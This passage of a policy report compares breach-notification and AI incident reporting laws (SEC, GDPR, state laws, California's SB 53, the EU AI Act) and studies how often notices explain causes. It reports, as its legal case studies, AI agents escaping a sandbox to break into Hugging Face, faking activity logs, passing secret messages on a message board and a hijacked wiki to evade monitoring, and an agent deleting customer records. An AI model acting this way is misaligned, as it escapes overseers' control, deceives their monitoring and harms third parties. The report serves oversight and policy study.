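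In November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Controllers would notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do it. They would use a common template and submit it through a single EU portal. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the changes, and the 72-hour rule applies until they take effect. The longer deadline might produce better first accounts, since engineers would have an extra day to read logs. But the higher threshold would mean that authorities don't hear about many smaller breaches, including some that give early warning of a fault that later does serious damage elsewhere.

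### What customers learn from state notices

American state data breach laws protect people against identity theft and fraud. They generally apply when an unauthorised person obtains certain kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number. California requires businesses to send each affected resident a letter titled "Notice of Data Breach". Its five headings cover the event itself, the kinds of data exposed, the company's response, the steps residents can take to protect themselves, and where to find out more.

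Under the first heading, California requires the business to give a general description of the breach, if it can determine one by then. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to a stranger. The business could probably meet the requirement by writing "An unauthorised person obtained a file containing your details". It could probably also meet it by writing "our AI agent could send any file to any address without approval", which another company could act on, but California leaves that choice to the business.

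Since 1 January 2026, California has given businesses 30 days from discovering a breach to notify affected residents. A business can take longer if the police need the delay, or if it is still working out the extent of the breach and securing its systems. If the breach affects more than 500 residents, the business must also send a sample letter to the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying them. The attorney general publishes these letters online. Customers harmed by a violation can sue for damages. New York adopted a 30-day limit in December 2024. Massachusetts sets no fixed number of days but requires notice "as soon as practicable and without unreasonable delay".

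Massachusetts forbids a company to tell residents the nature of a breach or how many residents it affected. The company's letter to them explains how to obtain a police report and freeze a credit file. The company must give the withheld details to the attorney general and the state's consumer affairs office, along with the name of whoever was responsible, if known. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks these rules. The statute does not explain the ban. It may be meant to avoid helping criminals, but it accomplishes little when the same company has described the breach to Californians in a letter that anyone can read online.

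### Who gets to read about the cause

Across the three regimes, regulators can generally learn more about a cause than the public can.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it | Must it give a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed company | Everyone | Only if the cause is a material aspect of the incident |
| GDPR notification | Controller of the data | Data protection authority | Not explicitly, but it must describe the breach's nature |
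| GDPR internal record | Controller of the data | The controller, and the authority on request | Yes, according to official guidance |
| GDPR notice to individuals | Controller of the data | People at high risk | Not explicitly, but it must describe the breach's nature |
| California letter | Business that owns the data | Affected residents, and everyone if there are more than 500 | A general description of what happened, if known |
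| Massachusetts report | Company that owns the data | Two state offices, and members of the public who request it | The breach's nature and who was responsible, if known |
| Massachusetts letter | Company that owns the data | Affected residents | No, and it may not describe the breach's nature |

Legislators may have written these rules to inform investors and victims, not to teach other companies. The required contents mostly support this reading. An investor wants to know what an incident will cost, and a customer wants to know whether to freeze a credit file. Neither needs to know which permission the agent had. When the SEC adopted its rule, it said it had shifted the focus from the details of an incident to its impact. It did so partly because companies had objected that the details would help attackers.

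That objection is reasonable for a flaw that other companies have yet to repair, but weaker for many of the conditions behind agent incidents. For instance, an attacker would gain very little from reading about the booking agent's confirmation switch. Item 1.05 does not require companies to disclose either kind of detail unless it is material.

Other companies can learn from these reports, but only if a regulator or a patient reader extracts the lessons. The European Data Protection Board has published a guide to 18 invented breaches, based on cases that national authorities had seen, with advice on preventing each one. An authority that receives thousands of confidential notifications can also spot a common fault and warn everyone without embarrassing any one company. Any engineer can search California's archive of letters, though the letters may not reveal much about causes.

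The United States has a separate law to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats with one another. It was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Its existence is further evidence that legislators did not expect breach notices to spread this information.

### When an agent incident counts

An agent can do serious damage without triggering any of these rules. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident, in the eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, requires an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or the information in them. If an agent deletes records using permissions the company gave it, the company might argue that nothing unauthorised happened. The SEC weakened that argument in 2023 when it said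 that an accident can count as unauthorised. But its example was customer data exposed to outsiders, and it is unclear whether the SEC would treat a mistaken deletion the same way.

The incident must also be material. Even if the direct cost is small, companies should consider damage to reputation and customer relationships and the chance of lawsuits, according to a summary of the rules on JD Supra. A series of related incidents can be material together even if each is trivial, according to another JD Supra commentary. This could matter for agents, because one badly chosen permission may produce hundreds of small errors before anyone notices.

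The travel agency whose booking agent deleted 140 real customers' records may or may not have to report the loss, depending mainly on where it operates. In Europe the deletion would be a personal data breach, since the agency accidentally lost personal data. It would probably have to notify the data protection authority, because people could lose trips they were paying for. In California or Massachusetts it would have no duty to notify anyone, because no outsider obtained the data. The SEC's rules would not apply to a small private agency.

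| Agent incident | SEC Item 1.05 | GDPR | California and Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes customer records | Possibly, if the company is listed and the loss is material | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Usually no |
| Emails Social Security numbers to a stranger | Yes, if the company is listed and the leak is material | Yes, if the GDPR covers the data | Probably yes |
| Breaks into another company and copies customer data | Yes, for the company broken into, if it is listed and the break-in is material | Yes, for the controller of the copied data | Probably yes, for the owner of the data, depending on its type |
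| Breaks into another company and copies only source code | As above | No, if the code contains no personal data | No |
| Starts a deletion that an employee stops in time | Very unlikely | No, if no data was lost or exposed | No |

California and Massachusetts breach laws exempt a good-faith acquisition of data by a company's "employee or agent", provided that nobody misuses the data afterwards. Legislators used "agent" to mean a person or firm acting on the company's behalf. It is unsettled whether a court would extend the word to software that copies a customer file it did not need.

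After a break-in, the company that held the data generally has to give notice. The company whose agent broke in may have the logs and instructions that explain what happened, but these laws generally don't require it to publish them. A vendor's customers face the same problem. Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles data for a customer has to alert the customer without undue delay, and the customer then notifies the authority. The vendor must also help, but the customer has to know what to ask for. The travel agency would have 72 hours to describe the behaviour of an agent whose logs it might never have seen.

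*First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) described in September 2026 a breach that had been reported to Spain's data protection authority, which was investigating it. An AI agent had allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. The GDPR does not mention AI, but it covers such a case because it applies to the loss or exposure of personal data, whatever the cause.

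It is harder to establish whether any company has named an AI agent as the cause of an incident in a Form 8-K. A company could comply with Item 1.05 by reporting "unauthorised activity" and its financial effect, so a search for "agent" would miss some of the relevant filings. Many AI developers have also been private companies with no duty to file, though that is beginning to change. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* that the company warned investors of severe cybersecurity risks from its own models. Once it is listed, Anthropic will have to decide whether each serious incident on its systems is material. If it decides that one is, it will have four business days to file.

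## What AI incident law requires, and whether it covered the Hugging Face breach

Data breach laws apply when someone loses or exposes information. A few newer laws cover what an AI model does, even if it doesn't touch anyone's data. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for developers of the most powerful models, and the European Union's AI Act has two sets of reporting rules. The question of how far these laws reach came up in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during an internal test of their hacking ability.

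### Three American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. As the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines them, "frontier developers" are those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

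- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

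A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

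The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not have to include the cause, the remedy or the names of those affected. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The GDPR requires more, since a breach notification must at least cover the likely consequences and the remedy.

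The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES can pass them to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but SB 53 does not provide for sending them to other companies. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page, though the office has to review only the developers' reports.

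Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Like the SEC's rules, this ban could apply to a misleading account of an incident but not to a company's silence about the cause.

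According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California does. Any gap in California's definition therefore exists in all three states.

None of these laws would cover the travel agency's lost bookings, because the vendor that sold the agent has not trained a frontier model, and the company that did would have no injury or billion-dollar loss to report.

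### What the EU asks for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives the details. The table compares SB 53 with the code, using a summary of the code by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

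| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Later reports | Optional amendment | Updates every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Contents | Date, reasons for reporting, short description, whether use was internal | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action, root cause analysis |
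| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office |

The code's root cause analysis goes further than anything the breach laws require. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include supplying incomplete information.

Article 73 separately requires reports of serious incidents with "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73 is unlikely to produce many reports before those dates.

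### Did California require OpenAI to report the breach?

The Hugging Face breach does not fit the first three categories of critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. That leaves the fourth category, which covers deceptive techniques and applies only if the incident meets every part of the definition.

The first requirement is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena examined the question in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents had escaped by exploiting a software flaw, which gets around a control but is not obviously deceptive.

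Facts published on 26 August make deception much easier to establish. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the breach with OpenAI's permission, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left one another secret messages, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Faking a log is deceptive in the ordinary sense, and the people most likely to be deceived were OpenAI's staff.

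Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* provides some evidence on the other side, from a conference talk by two OpenAI employees on 5 August. According to this account, concealment was not the main problem, because some of the agents appeared to recognise in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. But SB 53 does not require deception to be the main problem.

SB 53 also requires that the deception served to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The sandbox was a control, and activity logs are a basic monitoring tool. OpenAI could argue that the false entries made no difference, because its staff had far too much written reasoning to check and got their first useful clue from an unrelated outage about two months later. The law's wording could mean that the subversion must succeed or that an attempt is enough. If an attempt is enough, the faked logs probably qualify.

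SB 53 excludes deceptive behaviour only if it occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means using deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A test of whether a model will lie to its supervisors would qualify. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, and it used a sandbox to keep the models off the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

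OpenAI might argue that attacks on its own controls were to be expected because it had switched off the models' safety filters and told them to hack. But that argument would extend the exclusion to behaviour the company had set up the test to prevent. Arnold and Llerena also think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion. The exclusion applies only to the fourth category, so a loss of control that killed someone during an evaluation would still be reportable.

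The last requirement, that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that autonomous hacking makes models more dangerous, but so do most improvements in a model's abilities. They consider a breach with limited financial loss and no injuries to be a long way from one that kills dozens of people.

There is also a reasonable argument that SB 53 did cover the breach. The breach involved two of the three kinds of conduct in California's definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, and fell short only on the scale of the harm. Küsters adds that after OpenAI discovered and reset the agents' message board, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the agents resumed sharing ways to break through OpenAI's defences. Agents that can recover like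 this might do far more damage in a hospital's network than they did at Hugging Face. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes, which include alerting the government when dangerous capabilities emerge. However, the law gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk.

State officials have taken the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". This was 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident, but that statement does not address the faked logs.

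Based on the facts known in July, OpenAI probably had no clear duty to report. With the August findings, the breach probably meets every requirement except the last, which a court could decide either way. The 15-day period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, not when outsiders publish the evidence. If the incident qualified and OpenAI knew about the faked logs in July, the deadline would have passed before the public heard of them.

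The developer therefore first decides whether to report, using facts that perhaps no one else has. Arnold and Llerena object that this order is backwards, because the developer has to report only if a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, and it may take an investigation to find that out.

A mandatory report might have added little anyway, because it could have been shorter than the summary OpenAI published voluntarily, and other companies could not have read it. OpenAI also said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, though it is unclear from that statement how much it told them.

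### Testing before release in Europe

Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules too. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, and the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and it has said that the model mainly responsible was a research model it never released.

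The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI made that model widely available on 9 July. The answer might depend on what the model did before and after that date, and on whether a test of several models counts as pre-release testing when one of them is already on sale.

If Küsters is right, the same problem will recur, because developers run their most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they release it. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. California's law does cover models before release, since it applies as soon as a developer starts training a frontier model. Its report form also has a field for internal use.

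### The German wiki

In spring 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's monitoring did not catch this. Outside researchers found the posts.

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. It called the agents' behaviour misalignment, meaning they had acted in ways their developer did not intend. It also said the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they said anything publicly.

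OpenAI later sent an incident report to the European Commission. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that the Commission had received it but would not say when. He said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

The date matters because Article 55 requires a report without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives a provider five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If either limit applied, OpenAI may have missed it, or may have filed on time and told the public later. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to meet.

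It is also unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to report. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. The models may also not have been on the market, in which case OpenAI could have used the argument that Küsters makes about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI filed a report anyway, which suggests that companies may sometimes report more than the law requires, at least after the news is out.

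Reporting deadlines do not help if the provider does not notice the incident. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring companies that sign it to watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders a way to report problems. Even so, other companies first heard about the wiki from researchers and journalists, and they cannot see whatever OpenAI told the Commission about the cause.

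### Inquiries and proposals since July

Legislators questioned OpenAI and Anthropic at the August hearing (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Later that month, OpenAI asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

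Widening SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would probably take a new law. The act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits of the largest developers, so officials might have learned about weak safeguards without waiting for an incident.

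The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, though Representative Greg Casar has called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that President Trump had instead set out a self-regulatory safety framework for developers. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own reporting rules if that standard is at least substantially equivalent.

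Officials have also used older powers to demand information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball also described reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was widening an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

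On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A subpoena or lawsuit can force a company to hand over logs and internal messages, which SB 53 reports don't have to include.

### The case for light duties

California's legislators deliberately kept the law narrow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". In response to opponents, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that cause actual harm. This last change matters most for the Hugging Face breach, which would fit much more easily into a loss-of-control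 category that did not require an injury.

Supporters of light duties argue that nobody yet knows enough about these risks to write detailed rules. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without holding back a valuable technology. Others worry about competition. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has accused leading AI companies of wanting complicated rules that smaller rivals could not follow. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

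Some critics object to the law's vagueness. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill's whistleblower protections, criticizes undefined terms such as "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques". The disagreement over Hugging Face supports this criticism, since even specialists could not tell whether the law applied. When a reporting duty is vague, cautious companies may report too much while less cautious ones report nothing.

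Legislators kept the reports confidential because they found that publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That does not explain why the law provides no way to share the lessons privately with other companies.

Arnold and Llerena agree that reporting should take little effort, but they argue that the law can therefore require it more often. They would have companies report unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and failures of safety measures, even when nobody has been harmed. Most of these reports could have relaxed deadlines, and a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena also point out that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose incidents receive more scrutiny than those that don't.

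A lower threshold would create more work for officials. Most records in the Agent Incident Registry involved no documented harm, and an office that received reports of every such event would need staff to pick out the important ones. That is a good reason to set some threshold. But if a light law is meant to gather evidence before anyone writes stricter rules, it will gather very little with a threshold that usually requires death, injury or a billion dollars of damage.

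## What large samples of notices and statements reveal about causes

Laws on data breaches and AI incidents seldom require companies to publish the cause, but companies can volunteer it. Researchers have measured how often they do so by collecting hundreds or thousands of notices and recording what each contains. The largest samples cover data breaches, and most of those breaches were attacks by outsiders.

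### Breach notices that omit the method of attack

The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit that helps victims of identity theft, checks whether each breach notice gives the "attack vector", the kind of method the attacker used, such as phishing (tricking people with fake messages) or ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays). The center's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2025) gives the figures up to 2024, its *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the 2025 figure, and its *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026) gives the latest.

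| Period | Breaches and other exposures of data | Notices without attack details |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,278 | Under 1% |
| 2020 | 1,107 | Under 1% |
| 2021 | 1,859 | 7% |
| 2022 | 1,798 | 40% |
| 2023 | 3,202 | 45% |
| 2024 | 3,158 | 65% |
| 2025 | 3,322 | 70% |
| First half of 2026 | 1,803 | 76% |

The percentages overstate the loss of information. Organisations published 1,276 notices with attack details in 2019 and about 1,000 in 2025, a fall of roughly a fifth, while the number of notices without those details rose from 2 to 2,324. An engineer can still find plenty of examples of phishing attacks, but it has become much harder to work out which attacks are most common, because the companies that explain their breaches may differ from those that don't.

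The centre treats the attack vector as a root cause, but the vector usually explains only how the attacker got in. For example, "phishing" does not explain why one stolen password was enough to open a whole customer database. Some notices the centre counts as informative may therefore leave out the conditions that another company could correct.

Mistakes seem to get fuller explanations than attacks. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's 2024 data, 70% of the 2,525 notices about cyberattacks did not specify the method, compared with 7% of the 310 notices about system and human errors. An agent that emailed a customer list to the wrong person would probably count as an error, so the notice might be more likely to explain what happened. However, the comparison may overstate how often mistakes are explained, because the center can classify a breach as an error only if the organization discloses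 one. Some of the 288 other breaches it listed as unknown may have been undisclosed mistakes. It also put 130 of the 310 errors in a category called "other".

Publicly traded companies, which have extra duties to investors, were no more forthcoming in these notices than other organisations. They left out the method of attack in 74% of their notices about cyberattacks, compared with 69% for other organisations.

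The *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) from Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, another nonprofit, covers 1,969 breaches that organisations reported to US government agencies in the first half of 2026. The method was unknown for 34% of them, up from 23% in 2022. Much of the difference from the 76% in the table probably comes from definitions. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse accepts "hacking" as a method, while the Identity Theft Resource Center requires the kind of hacking. The Identity Theft Resource Center put 972 breaches, just over half its total, in a category for cyberattacks with no further detail, according to Digital Transactions (2026). Either percentage can mislead if it is quoted without saying what counted as an explanation.

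Privacy Rights Clearinghouse also found that government agencies are responsible for part of the trend. They increasingly publish a summary table without the company's letter, and without the letter, the cause is usually missing. Since 2022, the share of breaches with a public letter has fallen from 70% to 62%. Even among breaches whose full letter is public, the share with no identifiable method has more than doubled, so companies are apparently writing less about causes too.

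The record can be especially thin when a single supplier's failure affects thousands of customers. In April 2026, attackers broke into Canvas, a learning platform owned by Instructure, which says more than 8,000 institutions use it. The breach produced 15 public filings in four states, and 13 institutions filed their own notices. The attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people, but the filings confirm only about 18,400. A school that writes to parents about such a breach may know little about the cause beyond what its supplier has told it.

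### The wording of 161 letters

Counting the notices that omit a cause doesn't show how well the others explain it. In *You ‘Might’ Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) examined the wording of notices. They downloaded 548 records that companies had filed with Maryland's attorney general in the first half of 2018, removed duplicates and records without a letter to consumers, and chose 161 of the remaining 326 at random. Three researchers independently coded 20 letters to check that they applied the same rules. Their agreement score was 0.75, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. They then divided the letters among themselves.

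Of the 161 letters, 150 (93%) named a cause, but 11 of these referred only to "unauthorized access", without indicating who had gained access or to what. Altogether, 22 letters (14%) named no cause or named one too vaguely to be of much use. The Identity Theft Resource Center's claim that about 100% of notices gave attack details in 2019 and earlier therefore looks slightly high, but a discrepancy of this size could not account for the later rise to 76% in the share of notices without those details.

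Maryland's law did not require companies to name a cause, so those that did chose to. The lack of a requirement therefore can't by itself explain why so many later stopped. James Lee, president of the Identity Theft Resource Center, has urged businesses to "prioritize transparency over liability mitigation", which implies that he blames fear of lawsuits. That is plausible, but the counts don't show whether it is right. A rise in breaches at suppliers could also lead fewer companies to name a cause, because the company writing the letter might not know how the attackers got in.

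Zou and colleagues found hedging words such as "may" or "likely" in 70% of the letters, often in sentences about whether the reader's own data was involved. One company wrote about an incident that "may have affected your payment card information". Only 14% of the letters said plainly that the breach had exposed the reader's data. In 40%, the company said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data. This can be true and still reassure people too much, since criminals may use stolen data long after the letter arrives.

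Company statements are sometimes wrong. In January 2021 the American bank Flagstar told investors that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that attackers had taken customers' names, account numbers and Social Security numbers. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that Flagstar settled the case in December 2024 for $3.5 million, without admitting or denying the findings. A researcher coding Flagstar's statement could not have distinguished it from an honest one.

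Only 64% of the letters gave the date or period of the breach, and 65% gave the date the company discovered it. Without both dates, a reader can't tell how long the attackers went unnoticed, which often indicates how well the company's monitoring worked.

The letters were also long and hard to read. The median length was 1,575 words, or about six minutes of reading, and half the letters required at least the reading ability of an American tenth-grader, aged 15 or 16. This probably matters more to the victims of a breach than to engineers at other companies, but Zou and colleagues did not test how the wording affected either group.

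### What companies tell investors

Debevoise, the law firm, examined the filings of the first 26 companies to report an incident under Item 1.05, the SEC's rule on material cyber incidents. It counted how many gave various details, either in the first filing or in an amendment:

| Detail | Companies out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Someone accessed or took data | 20 |
| The incident disrupted operations | 17 |
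| The incident had a material impact | 9 |
| Who the suspected attacker was, by name or type | 6 |

Debevoise did not count how many companies explained why the attack had succeeded. The closest item it covered was the attacker's identity, which is a poor substitute because other companies can do little with knowing that a criminal gang was responsible. First accounts of the attacker can also be wrong. One company blamed a foreign state and later amended its filing to blame a cybercrime group.

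Half of the 26 companies filed amendments. The amendments added details about the repair, the impact, the nature of the incident and what the attackers did next, so anyone who reads only the first filing will underestimate what companies eventually disclose. SEC staff have occasionally asked for more detail. After AT&T reported in July 2024 that phone records for nearly all its customers had been stolen, SEC staff asked the company to describe "the methods used by the hackers", among other things.

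Other studies of these filings mostly agree that they come quickly and contain little. The law firm Paul Hastings (2024) analysed 75 disclosures by 48 companies and found that 78% came within eight days of the company discovering the incident. Fewer than 10% of the companies specified the incident's material impact, according to Morrison's summary, *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) concluded that companies gave little more than the minimum detail. However, Greenberg Traurig found that recent filings included more detail about the affected systems and data. That is an improvement, but a list of affected systems doesn't explain how the attacker reached them.

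In the doctoral thesis *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, Bell (2026) compared filings from before and after the rule took effect. Companies now disclose incidents much sooner, but their first filings are shorter and less specific. They are also more likely to discuss whether the incident is material and to file a follow-up. Share prices react more strongly to these filings than to other kinds of breach disclosure, even after controlling for the incident's severity. Bell concludes that the rule has made disclosure more informative for investors. This is compatible with the complaints about missing detail, since investors and engineers need different facts.

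All of these samples are small, so one or two unusually frank companies could noticeably change the percentages. By May 2026, only 29 companies had filed under Item 1.05 and 50 had reported incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's (2026) summary of Debevoise's later figures.

### Whether the company knew the cause

Counting notices can show that companies often leave out causes, but not why. Suppose 70 out of 100 notices give no cause. Perhaps 30 of those companies had not yet found it, 20 were protecting systems they had not finished repairing, and 20 were worried about lawsuits. Or perhaps all 70 were worried about lawsuits. A researcher who has only the notices would count 70 in both cases.

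Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, came closer to separating these possibilities because they did not rely on companies to disclose incidents. They used a university database of ransomware attacks to identify the 61 victims that were listed American companies. They then collected 314 of these companies' annual reports from 2018 to 2023, extracted 7,681 statements about cybersecurity and sorted them by subject.

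A quarter of the companies never mentioned ransomware in any of these reports, though they presumably knew they had been attacked with it. The omission was not necessarily improper. Some companies may have used a vaguer term, such as "cyber incident", and others may have judged the attack too minor to matter to investors. About a third of the 61 companies described harm from cyber incidents as immaterial at least once.

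After an attack, the typical number of statements about cybersecurity in the companies' annual reports roughly doubled, from 11 to about 22. Most of these were warnings about what might go wrong. In the year of the attack, 87% of companies discussed damage from cyber incidents, but only 55% described how they had responded to one. A longer report is therefore weak evidence of a fuller explanation.

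Adams and Moore's categories covered possible risks, precautions, damage and responses, the subjects that matter most to investors. None covered the conditions that let the attackers in, so the study cannot show how many companies explained those conditions.

### Outages and failures of AI

Many agent incidents resemble software outages more than data theft, since outages often begin with a company's own change or mistake. Gunawi and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, collected news stories and public post-mortems about 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. For more than half of the outages, these accounts gave no root cause. Customers notice an outage immediately, so a company can hardly avoid admitting it, but the company can restore the service without explaining what went wrong.

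Researchers who study AI failures rely heavily on databases that outsiders have assembled. Anyone can suggest an incident to the AI Incident Database, a public archive, and its editors decide which to include. The OECD's monitor uses software to find online news reports of AI incidents and classify them. Wei and Heim write that independent databases such as the AI Incident Database often lack the information needed to draw safety lessons, partly because industry and government contribute little to them. Most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society. By contrast, a US directory of dam failures draws on federal programmes, professional organisations and dam engineers, who are much more likely to know why a dam failed.

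A database built from press reports can contain only what journalists learned about causes, so a table of causes compiled from it partly reflects what companies chose to tell the press. If a company tells reporters that a customer made a mistake, and nobody investigates further, that explanation will probably be recorded as the cause. Ten articles based on the same press release may look like ten sources. If a company repairs the damage before any journalist hears of it, the incident may never enter the database.

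The numbers also depend on where the editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026. Atherton was searching news media in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe at the time, and several of the additions were scams from that region in 2023 and 2024. A researcher who treated entry dates as incident dates would mistake these older scams for a wave of fraud in early 2026. Atherton calls the database's coverage a fraction of what really happens. The entries use words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" because the editors are recording unverified claims.

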